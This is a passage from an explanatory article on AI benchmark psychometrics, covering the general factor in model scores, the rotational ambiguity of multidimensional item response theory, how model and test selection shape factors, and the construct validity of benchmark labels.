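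Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar division between developers. Four of the top five models on their second component are Claude models, and GPT-5.4 is among the bottom five. But this component contrasts coding and long documents with web search and competition maths, which is a different set of skills from the one Epoch found. The difference between Claude and OpenAI's models therefore seems more robust than any description of which skills separate them.

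### Three explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. They do so because customers want models that can do everything, so the scores still rise together.

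AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but soon beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Correlations between benchmark scores can't show whether models have one general ability or separate skills that all rise with the developer's budget. Suppose maths and coding are separate skills, and a model's level in each is the sum of its developer's budget and some luck that is independent for each skill. If the variance of the budgets is three times that of the luck, the two skills correlate at 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. This is close to the correlations in real benchmark data, although in this example getting better at maths does nothing for coding.

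A third explanation is that newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. Among children aged 6 to 16, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate strongly when their results come from models with a wide range of release dates. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would score the newer of those two higher. In the budget example, comparing only developers with similar budgets would lower the correlation. It would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 if the variance of those budgets equaled that of the luck.

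This third explanation is partly compatible with the first, since greater size may raise a single underlying ability. Comparing models of the same size and age could distinguish the two, because the general factor should disappear among such models if size and age explain everything.

Some evidence supports the contingent world, in which improving one skill does not improve all the others. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a growing set of techniques for including task-relevant data in a model's initial training. Epoch AI regards its second component as slight evidence too, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. It gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, since they would have less reason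 to buy this data if improving one skill improved the rest.

An experiment in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) seems to support the deep world. Every model received the same training for each benchmark before being tested on it, so no model had an advantage from earlier preparation. The model rankings then became much more similar across benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for nearly all the variation. Unequal preparation therefore makes rankings differ between benchmarks, and the general factor can't just be a result of some developers preparing more thoroughly than others.

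But the experiment measures how well models learn a task when someone trains them on it. A single general capacity to learn, perhaps due mostly to size, would explain the result even if training on one task never helped with another. Models in the contingent world could well be able to learn any task but have to learn each one separately.

### Whether the factor is only model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. It compares two ways of estimating capabilities from scores and then combines them.

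One is the factor model that psychologists use:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of its capabilities, and L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each capability. The last term, e, covers anything specific to a single test, such as an odd answer format. Principal component analysis uses nearly the same equation but leaves out e, so the peculiarities of individual tests end up in the capability estimates.

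The other is the observational scaling law of Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's score from c, the amount of computation used to train it:

score = σ(α + β log c),

where σ is the logistic curve and α and β are constants for the benchmark. Some developers get more out of the same computation than others, so researchers need a separate law for each family of models, and most families have few members. Ruan and colleagues replaced log c with a short list of capabilities, s:

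score ≈ σ(α + β · s), with s ≈ t log c + v.

The values t and v describe how efficiently a family, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, turns computation into capabilities. Capabilities relate to scores in the same way for every family, so researchers can fit that relation to all models at once. To get s, Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. Three components explained 96.7 percent of the variance, and the first alone explained about 80 percent. They then used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on other, more complex tasks, and these predictions were better than those based on computation or model size.

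Principal component analysis and factor analysis both tend to recover a model's size from its benchmark scores, even though neither uses size as an input. Larger models do better on nearly every test, so a quantity that rises with size accounts for part of the variation in all the scores at once. Principal component analysis puts as much variance as possible into the first component, and the usual way of fitting a factor model has a similar effect.

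Kearns therefore built size into the factor model. In the combined model, each capability equals w log n plus a remainder, where n is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and w is the effect of size on that capability. The combined model keeps the error term e but replaces the straight line between capability and score with a logistic curve that starts at the score for random guessing.

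The data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard and cover 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. Kearns held out one task at a time and estimated capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fit the relation between capabilities and scores on the weakest 80 percent of results on the held-out task, and used it to predict the strongest 20 percent. The table gives the average squared error on a transformed scale, where lower is better.

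| Method | All 19 tasks | Without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The combined model has a lower average error than the observational scaling law and beats it on 12 of the 19 tasks. But the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and if the two methods were equally good, the combined model would still win on at least 12 tasks about 18 percent of the time. About 70 percent of the gap comes from one task, "temporal sequences", which involves working out when a person had free time during a day. The results therefore don't show that the combined model predicts better.

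The gap between size alone and the other two methods is much larger, and both of them beat size alone on every task. Test scores evidently contain a lot of information about a model that its size doesn't.

This casts doubt on Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is an illusion created by size, as do other results in the thesis. When Kearns removes the effect of size, the average rank correlation between tasks falls from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance falls from about 62 to 49 percent, so most of that share remains. Size also explains only 47 percent of the variation in the dominant factor.

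The thesis's main argument is that the dominant factor breaks up in the combined model. In an ordinary factor model, one factor had 72 percent of the shared variance, while the combined model had three factors with 41, 36 and 14 percent. But removing size from the combined model and keeping the logistic curve gave nearly the same split (41, 37 and 14 percent), so the curve broke up the dominant factor and size made almost no difference.

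Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because two models of equal size may have had very different amounts of training. What remains after Kearns removes the effect of size could partly reflect those differences in training. The 19 tasks also come from one multiple-choice benchmark, so a held-out task is more like the other tasks than a new kind of test would be.

Other studies also find that size explains only part of the differences between models. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlates with the number of parameters at 0.54, so the number of parameters accounts for 29 percent of its variance, and the gains shrink as models get larger. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits benchmark results into eight factors and finds that extra parameters help little with seven of them. It attributes high scores on those seven to how well the training data and the model's design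 suit the skill.

### The general factor over time

If release dates produced the general factor, it would be weaker among models from the same period. Krakauer tested this with five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90 percent of the variance across 19 models. Krakauer then removed the linear trend over time from each benchmark, leaving only how far each model scored above or below the level expected for its release date. The first component's share fell to 77 percent, and all the correlations stayed positive. So release date inflates the general factor but doesn't account for most of it.

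Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. It explained 92 percent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers mostly built larger versions of similar systems. It explained 77 percent among models from April to September 2024, after developers had begun to specialise. Among models released since then, which include the first reasoning models, it explained 64 percent on a set of four benchmarks.

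These figures are suggestive at best, because the first two come from seven models each and the last from four. A correlation of 0.9 across seven models has a 95 percent interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, so a fall from 92 to 77 percent could easily be chance. Saturation can also lower the correlations even if no model has specialised, because differences near full marks are small and partly random. Krakauer calls the results provisional and finds no statistically significant second component in any period.

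Removing the general factor can make correlations between benchmarks negative even if models don't gain in one skill at the expense of another. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, what is left of each model's scores has to add up to nearly zero. A model that is above its own average on some tests must then be below it on others, and the remaining correlations average about −1/4. Krakauer claims that models do trade one skill for another because 7 of the 10 remaining correlations are negative, but their average of −0.24 is almost exactly what would occur without a trade-off.

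The individual remaining correlations are more informative than their average. Competition maths and graduate-level science stay positively correlated, as do school maths and programming. These pairings may reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine procedure, though 19 models are too few to say so with confidence.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results in cases that ordinary benchmark tables don't cover.

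| Observation | One underlying ability | Developers improve everything | Size and release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual test that no developer trained for | Agrees with the usual ranking | Agrees weakly or not at all | Agrees only if the models differ in size or age |
| Extra training on one skill | Improves other skills too | Improves mainly that skill | No clear prediction |
| Models of the same size and age | Tests still correlate | Tests correlate if developers' efforts differ | Correlations disappear |

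Evidence from Kearns and Krakauer on the last row counts against size or release date as a complete explanation, but neither study controls for size and release date together, or for the amount of training. Their results also can't separate the first two explanations, because developers may put more effort into one model than into another of the same size and age.

Epoch AI proposes giving models an unusual test, one that measures something odd and is absent from all training data, to see whether the results still follow general capability. Epoch notes two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure that a test is unusual. Tests on which leading models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the unusual tests that become well known may not be typical.

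Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to such a test by adapting three tasks that psychologists use with patients. In the first, the model completes a grid of patterns. In the second, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones. In the third, it has to discover a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the overall result on the three tasks correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

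This fits the idea of a single ability, but the ten models ranged from weak to strong, and with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.97. The tasks are also well known, so the models' training may have included similar ones. In the part that showed the pattern grids as images, scores correlated at only 0.09 with the general average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, across the six models with results for both. Solving visual patterns may therefore be a partly separate skill, although these samples are too small to settle it.

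Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) makes targeted training much harder. A model receives a game position as text and has to choose a move. Epoch doesn't reveal the game, the prompts, the positions or the transcripts. A model's training data may still include text about the game.

For another benchmark, based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI plots each model's score next to the score predicted from its ECI. This is the right kind of comparison for the unusual test, but researchers would also have to compare models of similar size and age to rule out those explanations. If the ECI still predicted which of them did better at an unfamiliar game, that would be good evidence for a broad ability. Epoch includes both games in the ECI, so a strict test would use a version of the index without them.

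Researchers could directly test the transfer of skills, in the second row of the table, by training each copy of one model on a different skill and measuring how much its other skills improve. Every copy would have the same size, age and earlier training, so only the new training could explain a difference. Comparisons between finished models can't test transfer directly.

The answer affects how far we can rely on the general factor. If the factor reflects a single ability, a high score should carry over to tasks developers have never considered. If developers are improving many skills separately, the score will still predict performance in fields they invest in, such as coding, but a company with an unusual task would have to test the model on that task. Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving broadly in that case too, as long as developers can pay to work on each skill.

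## Separating several capabilities, and why the answer is not unique

Two models can have the same overall score although one codes well and reads images badly and the other does the reverse. To tell them apart, researchers give each model several abilities and let each test question draw on them to different degrees. The usual method is multidimensional item response theory, which extends the formula behind the ECI. With two abilities, it is

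P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's levels on the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the question's weights on them, d is the question's difficulty, and σ is the logistic curve. A question with weights of 1 and 0 depends only on the first ability. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

As with the ECI, researchers estimate all these values together from the observed answers. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis*, note that an analyst then has to decide how many abilities to assume and how to interpret them. Data help a lot in choosing the number of abilities but much less in interpreting them.

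### Two descriptions of the same answers

Suppose an analyst describes two models by their maths and language abilities and gets these invented results.

| | Algebra | Essays | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on maths | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on language | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difficulty | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Model A (maths 3, language 1) | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Model B (maths 0, language 2) | 12% | 73% | 27% |

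Another analyst describes each model by its overall level, which is the average of the two abilities, and its lean towards language, which is half the amount by which language exceeds maths. Model A has an overall level of 2 and a lean of −1, and Model B has 1 for both. With suitable weights, this description gives exactly the same predictions as the original one.

| | Algebra | Essays | Word problems |
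|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on overall level | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weight on lean | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difficulty | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Model A (overall 2, lean −1) | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Model B (overall 1, lean 1) | 12% | 73% | 27% |

For Model A on algebra, the second description gives 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 3. Subtracting the difficulty of 2 leaves 1, and σ(1) is 73 percent. The first description also gives 3 − 2 = 1.

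If we plot the models with maths on the horizontal axis and language on the vertical axis, the second analyst has rotated the axes by 45 degrees and changed the unit. Any other angle would work too. Chen and Zhang state the general rule that for every such change in the abilities, a matching change in the weights leaves all the predictions the same. More questions or more models wouldn't help us choose between the two descriptions, because both fit any set of answers equally well.

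The choice of description still affects what people conclude. In the first, each model is better at one thing. In the second, Model A has the higher overall level and Model B only leans towards language.

Some conclusions don't depend on the angle of the axes. For example, word problems lie halfway between algebra and essays in both descriptions. Claims about which tests resemble each other are therefore safer than claims about what the axes are.

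### Ways to choose the axes

One common solution is to choose axes on which most weights are close to zero, so that each ability is tied to only a few tests. In the example, maths and language have two zeros among their six weights, while overall level and lean have only one, so this rule selects maths and language. If the test set contained three sets of word problems instead of one, maths and language would still have two zeros, but overall level and lean would have three. The rule would then select overall level and lean, even though the models hadn't changed. Real rotation methods use smoother criteria than counting zeros, but they also depend on the mix of tests.

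The alternative is for the analyst to decide beforehand which questions draw on which abilities, rather than infer this from the answers. A zero marks an ability that a question does not draw on. Chen and Zhang explain that this approach removes the ambiguity if the analyst puts the zeros in suitable places.

In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 3,811 models and 9,523 questions. They fitted a model with 232 to 1,024 unnamed abilities several times from different random starting values. The same ability in two runs had a correlation of about zero. Even after they rotated one run to match the other as closely as possible, the average correlation was only 0.10 to 0.43.

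*Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (2026) distinguishes the ambiguity due to rotation from the ambiguity due to assuming too many abilities. A model fitted with hundreds of abilities may well have both.

When Arda and colleagues fixed 100 named skills in advance and linked each question to some of them, the correlation between runs rose to 0.96. Part of this stability comes from the setup, since a skill tied to the same questions in every run can't swap places with another. The correlation shows that the method gives repeatable results, but a poor list of skills might also give repeatable results.

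### How the choice of models shapes the factors

Factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models differ. The ADeLe Team, which defines capabilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores, points out that an ability that nearly all models of a generation share will not appear as a factor. Neither will one that nearly all of them lack. The structure of abilities in people is fairly stable over time, but developers keep replacing the population of AI models.

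Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, mostly from 2020 to 2022, on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82 percent of the variance, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). They used a rotation that allows factors to correlate, and comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51.

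The three factors seem to reflect real differences. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which an overall score would hide. Burnell and colleagues also got much the same factors from a second, Bayesian analysis. But both analyses used the same 29 models, and the first fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

The "reasoning" factor may largely reflect whatever two models did unusually well. In the published scores, two large InstructGPT models from OpenAI scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, and the next model scored 1.04. Those two models account for about 78 percent of the variance in the reasoning scores. One of the tasks that depend most on this factor is recognising toxic comments, which Burnell had classified beforehand as a test of comprehension. The language modelling scores also depend heavily on one model, the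 smallest InstructGPT, which scored −4.00 and accounts for more than half of the variance.

Larger samples should help, but AI data are difficult in other ways too. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 sets of conditions based on six real benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and question-level results when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed, both of which are common in AI evaluation.

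### How the choice of tests shapes the factors

*BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, covers 100 language models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The method used no information about which benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing. Ai2 found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, and found them again each time it repeated the analysis from scratch.

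That result depends partly on the choice of tests. Ai2 included six reasoning benchmarks and ten from its safety suite, and a third dimension might have appeared if it had also included several translation or vision tests. The direction of an axis is also arbitrary, because flipping an axis and its weights together leaves the predictions unchanged. On one of Ai2's charts, for example, a lower value on the safety dimension means a safer model.

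BenchMIRT is more informative about individual tests. BBQ, which tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, usually counts as a safety benchmark, but its results followed reasoning much more closely than safety. One BBQ question involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. Answering it requires keeping track of who is who and relying on the evidence given, so a model can get it wrong without being prejudiced about age.

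This finding has good support. In Burnell and colleagues' study, BBQ had a weight of 1.01 on the reasoning factor and almost none on the other two (weights can exceed 1 when factors correlate). The two studies used different sets of models and tests. The finding also doesn't depend on the angle of the axes, because it concerns which tests resemble each other.

BenchMIRT also separates questions within a benchmark. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email, but it also includes requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Results on requests like the phishing one tracked the safety dimension, while results on the copyright requests tracked it much less.

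Ai2 found a single safety dimension, but Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a different set of safety tests and settled on three factors. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they analysed 134 models on eight benchmarks and identified the factors as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context.

TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, was grouped with different tests in the two studies. It had a weight of 1.03 on Burnell's reasoning factor, which also included mathematics. In the safety study, which had no mathematics tests, it formed the truthfulness factor with a test of refusing risky requests. The studies also used different models and scoring, so the choice of tests may not be the only reason for the difference.

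The number of factors is uncertain too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used several standard criteria, some of which supported three factors and others two. In a separate analysis of the individual questions, they measured how well versions with different numbers of dimensions predicted the answers of models left out of the fit. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the fit makes the actual answers, by 14,718 units. A third added 6,794 and a fourth 2,286. The researchers consider at least two dimensions well established and the third a more modest addition.

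### People and AI systems on one scale

Comparing models with people is harder still, because different tasks are difficult for each. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected human results for a September 2026 index that extends the ECI to four abilities. Skilled generalists (capable people without training in the relevant field) score 98 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI but only 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. That is slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models do better on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-AGI.

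On the ECI's scale, the generalists' results would make GPQA Diamond harder than ARC-AGI, while a model that answers most of GPQA Diamond's science questions but fails most of ARC-AGI's puzzles would make ARC-AGI harder. A single axis can't represent both orderings. For the one-axis version of its index, the Lab left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

Before comparing two groups on one scale, psychometricians require *measurement invariance*, meaning that the questions measure the same thing in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must check this before they interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's. One check is whether the questions have the same order of difficulty for models as for people. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric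 Calibration* (2026), language models can preserve much of the human order, but the match varies widely across subjects and tests.

In its index, the Lab treats nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the models, and names the four axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The comparisons below are for the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
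|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology | Probably above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other older tests | Not known |

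The last axis shows again how the set of models can shape a factor. The eight benchmarks that define this axis most clearly were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the axis may partly reflect when developers used a test rather than what the test requires.

Only 6 percent of the index's table of scores is filled. The average test-taker has about six scores, and the method has to estimate four abilities from them. When the Lab fitted the model without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

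The Lab then added two assumptions. The first put the human groups in a partial order, so that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as any one of its members. With this assumption alone, the runs still produced different axes. The second favoured estimates in which each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, is better than the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes.

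Even then, six of the runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently from the other four. The two solutions fit the scores equally well but lead to different conclusions. In the six runs, the best models are probably above average people on fluid intelligence, while in the other four they are still below. For agentic capabilities, the six runs imply that models will overtake committees of experts by mid-2027, while the other four imply that models will soon have overtaken everyone.

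The assumptions are reasonable, but they affect the answer. The expectation that new models improve on old ones also makes the Lab's forecasts less independent because, where scores are scarce, part of the progress being extrapolated may come from that expectation.

The human groups are composites rather than real individuals. On biology questions, the "domain expert" is someone with a PhD in biology, while on a set of hard maths problems, it is a student who won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that falls short of this composite expert on some axis may still have a broader range of abilities than any single person.

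### What better predictions can settle

Supporters of several axes can reply that the extra axes improve predictions. The Lab held out individual scores and measured how probable its statistical model made them. The four-axis version with both assumptions beat the one-axis version by about 1,000 log-likelihood units, with a standard error of 33. This is good evidence that one axis misses something important, at least when the table includes both people and models.

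But the same test provides little evidence about which axes are right. The four-axis version without the added assumptions was only about 107 units worse than the final one, so it achieved roughly nine tenths of the improvement even though different runs still produced different axes.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in HarmBench, using 81 AI models and 398 questions. It measured errors in predicting held-out answers with log-loss, where lower is better. Log-loss was 0.470 for the standard statistical model with one dimension and 0.322 for the best one-dimensional version. With two to ten unnamed dimensions, it stayed between 0.282 and 0.287.

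Stewart and colleagues also tried dimensions they had named in advance. Three dimensions based on the form of the request gave an error of 0.258, and seven based on the kind of harm gave 0.255. These two ways of dividing the same benchmark predict almost equally well, so prediction gives little reason to choose between them. The researchers prefer the three dimensions because they are simpler.

In the SkillEval experiment, the unnamed abilities were less stable than the named skills but made better predictions. On questions left out of the fit, they ranked right answers above wrong ones about 75 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the named skills. The unnamed abilities are therefore a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to fill gaps in a table of scores, but showing that a model's reasoning has improved requires abilities that keep their meaning from one analysis to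 the next.

The Lab's left-out scores, like those in the ECI's cross-validation, come from benchmarks that other test-takers have taken, so the method can estimate how much each benchmark depends on each ability. For a new task, someone has to provide these estimates, either by testing some models on the task or by judging what it requires.

The training experiments that could test for transfer between skills could also help researchers choose the axes. Suppose extra training raises Model B's maths from 0 to 2 and leaves its language at 2. In the first description, only the maths number changes. In the second, the overall level rises from 1 to 2 and the lean falls from 1 to 0. If many kinds of training changed maths and language separately, researchers would have a good reason to treat them as the two abilities, even though both descriptions predict the same scores. If training usually raised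 both together, overall level and lean would be the more useful description.

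## Whether a capability's name fits what was measured

Researchers have to name the abilities their analysis produces, just as benchmark makers name their tests, and readers draw conclusions from those names. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that people interpret a word like "reasoning" the same way for a language model as for a person, so they expect a model that reasons well to handle maths problems and complicated legal cases. But in Burnell and colleagues' study, recognising toxic comments was one of the tasks that depended most on the "reasoning" factor.

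Psychologists use the word *construct* for a trait, such as reasoning, that they want to measure but can't observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is named for, and researchers assess it using several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Question to ask about a "reasoning" benchmark |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the main kinds of reasoning and little else? |
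| Convergent | Do other reasoning tests rank the models in a similar order? |
| Discriminant | Do tests of other things, such as knowledge, rank them less similarly? |
| Criterion | Do models with higher scores do better at real work that requires reasoning? |

A test can have poor content even if every question is sound. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark built from them can't show how a model copes with larger numbers. To illustrate criterion evidence, Freiesleben imagines someone choosing a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. That person should first check that models with higher scores are better at filling in tax forms.

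### What benchmark papers report

Many benchmark makers provide little of this evidence. Bean and colleagues used a keyword search and then GPT-4o mini to screen 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers considered 48 percent of those definitions contested. Only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. The choice of questions was also often haphazard. Twelve percent of the benchmarks used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27 percent relied on such data in part. Only 17 percent used any random sampling, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

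Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About 53 percent gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35 percent compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, which is the minimum needed for convergent evidence.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at these conferences. It mostly records what the papers reported, so a benchmark with a poor write-up could still be a good test.

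Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the construct, separate it from other skills, choose representative questions and explain any reuse of older data. They also recommend checking for contamination, reporting uncertainty, analysing the models' errors and justifying the link between the test and the construct.

Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its makers present it as a probe of informal reasoning and attribute its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a test of school maths, but they want more clarity from anyone who treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. Analysing errors would also help, because a model that misreads the problems needs a different remedy from one that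 reads them correctly but reasons badly.

### Whether "reasoning" tests differ from "knowledge" tests

To gather convergent and discriminant evidence, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers said they measured. They then left out eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores barely differed and four because of problems with answer formats.

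Models that ranked high on one reasoning benchmark usually ranked high on others, which is good convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence was poor, because model rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often matched as closely as rankings on two reasoning benchmarks did.

The researchers found the same thing in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers twice, first using one ability for both benchmarks, then using a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities raised accuracy by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ from each other at least as much as they differ from knowledge benchmarks.

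A general factor would raise all these correlations, and Desai and colleagues did not remove it. But if the reasoning tests also shared a separate ability, they should still correlate more with each other than with the knowledge tests. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, so large differences in overall strength may have hidden smaller differences in reasoning. For now, the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" seem to add little information beyond an overall score.

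Refusal tests, which check that a model declines harmful requests, seemed easier to distinguish from over-refusal tests, which check that it accepts harmless ones. Using separate abilities improved the predictions for such pairs by 0.062. However, models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other, so both may measure a single trait, caution, that helps on the first kind and hurts on the second. The study's single-ability model can't represent an inverse relationship, so the improvement doesn't show that there are two traits.

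A test's format can affect its scores more than the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a multiple-choice reasoning test correlates at 0.8 with a multiple-choice knowledge test but at only 0.5 with a reasoning test that requires written answers. The scores would then reflect the format more than the reasoning. Desai and colleagues looked for this effect in benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified formats only by whether a language model scored the test, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher correlations. However, refusal tests often use written answers and a language model as judge, so format and concept are hard to separate completely.

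Averaging scores from many benchmarks doesn't remove an error they share, such as the effect of a common format. This weakens Kearns's argument for evaluating capabilities. Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular maths benchmark, and expects many imperfect benchmarks together to give a better estimate by the law of large numbers.

The study also identifies individual benchmarks whose names may not fit what they measure. It supports the finding from BenchMIRT and Burnell's study that scores on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, mostly track reasoning ability. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

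In another bias test, DecodingTrust-Fair, models use details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A model loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. Models with more knowledge tended to score worse, and scores were more closely related to knowledge than to results on other bias tests. A model with more information about real inequality may predict larger gaps between groups, which would lower its score. The test may still be useful to a bank that wants equal predictions, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more prejudiced.

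### A network of tested relations

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of a set of logic puzzles and its developer announces that the model can reason. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what would justify that claim.

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable results. They called this set of relations a *nomological network*. Researchers test a measure's validity by checking whether its scores have the relations that the network predicts.

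Freiesleben recommends this approach for language models and suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would write separate tests for several reasoning tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism and planning. They would compare each test with an independently made test of the same task, then combine the test scores into a weighted average. That average should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores.

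On this account, the logic puzzles alone can't show that the model reasons, because they cover only one part of the network. If the model did well on all the reasoning tasks and the predicted relations held across many models, the developer's claim would be justified relative to that theory of reasoning.

If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on reasoning benchmarks struggled with tasks in invented languages. One explanation is that the new tasks measure something other than reasoning. The paper rejects this because the tasks require abstracting from meaning, as does much of what people call reasoning. It argues that the older benchmarks are at fault. That is plausible, but a researcher with a narrower idea of reasoning could keep those benchmarks and conclude that the new tasks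 don't measure reasoning.

Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since AI researchers have only begun to validate them carefully. But the theory of human abilities may also not fit language models. Ilić and Gignac's data, for example, didn't support the separate factors for reasoning and knowledge that such theories predict. Nearly all capability tests correlate in language models, so the predicted independence of reasoning and emotional intelligence may not hold either.

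Researchers can revise the network for AI, but "reasoning" then no longer means quite what it means for people, and keeping that meaning was the main reason to start from a human theory. They also need to state their predictions before they see the scores. Otherwise they could revise the network after every failure, and no result would count against the claim that a model reasons.

### An argument from score to use

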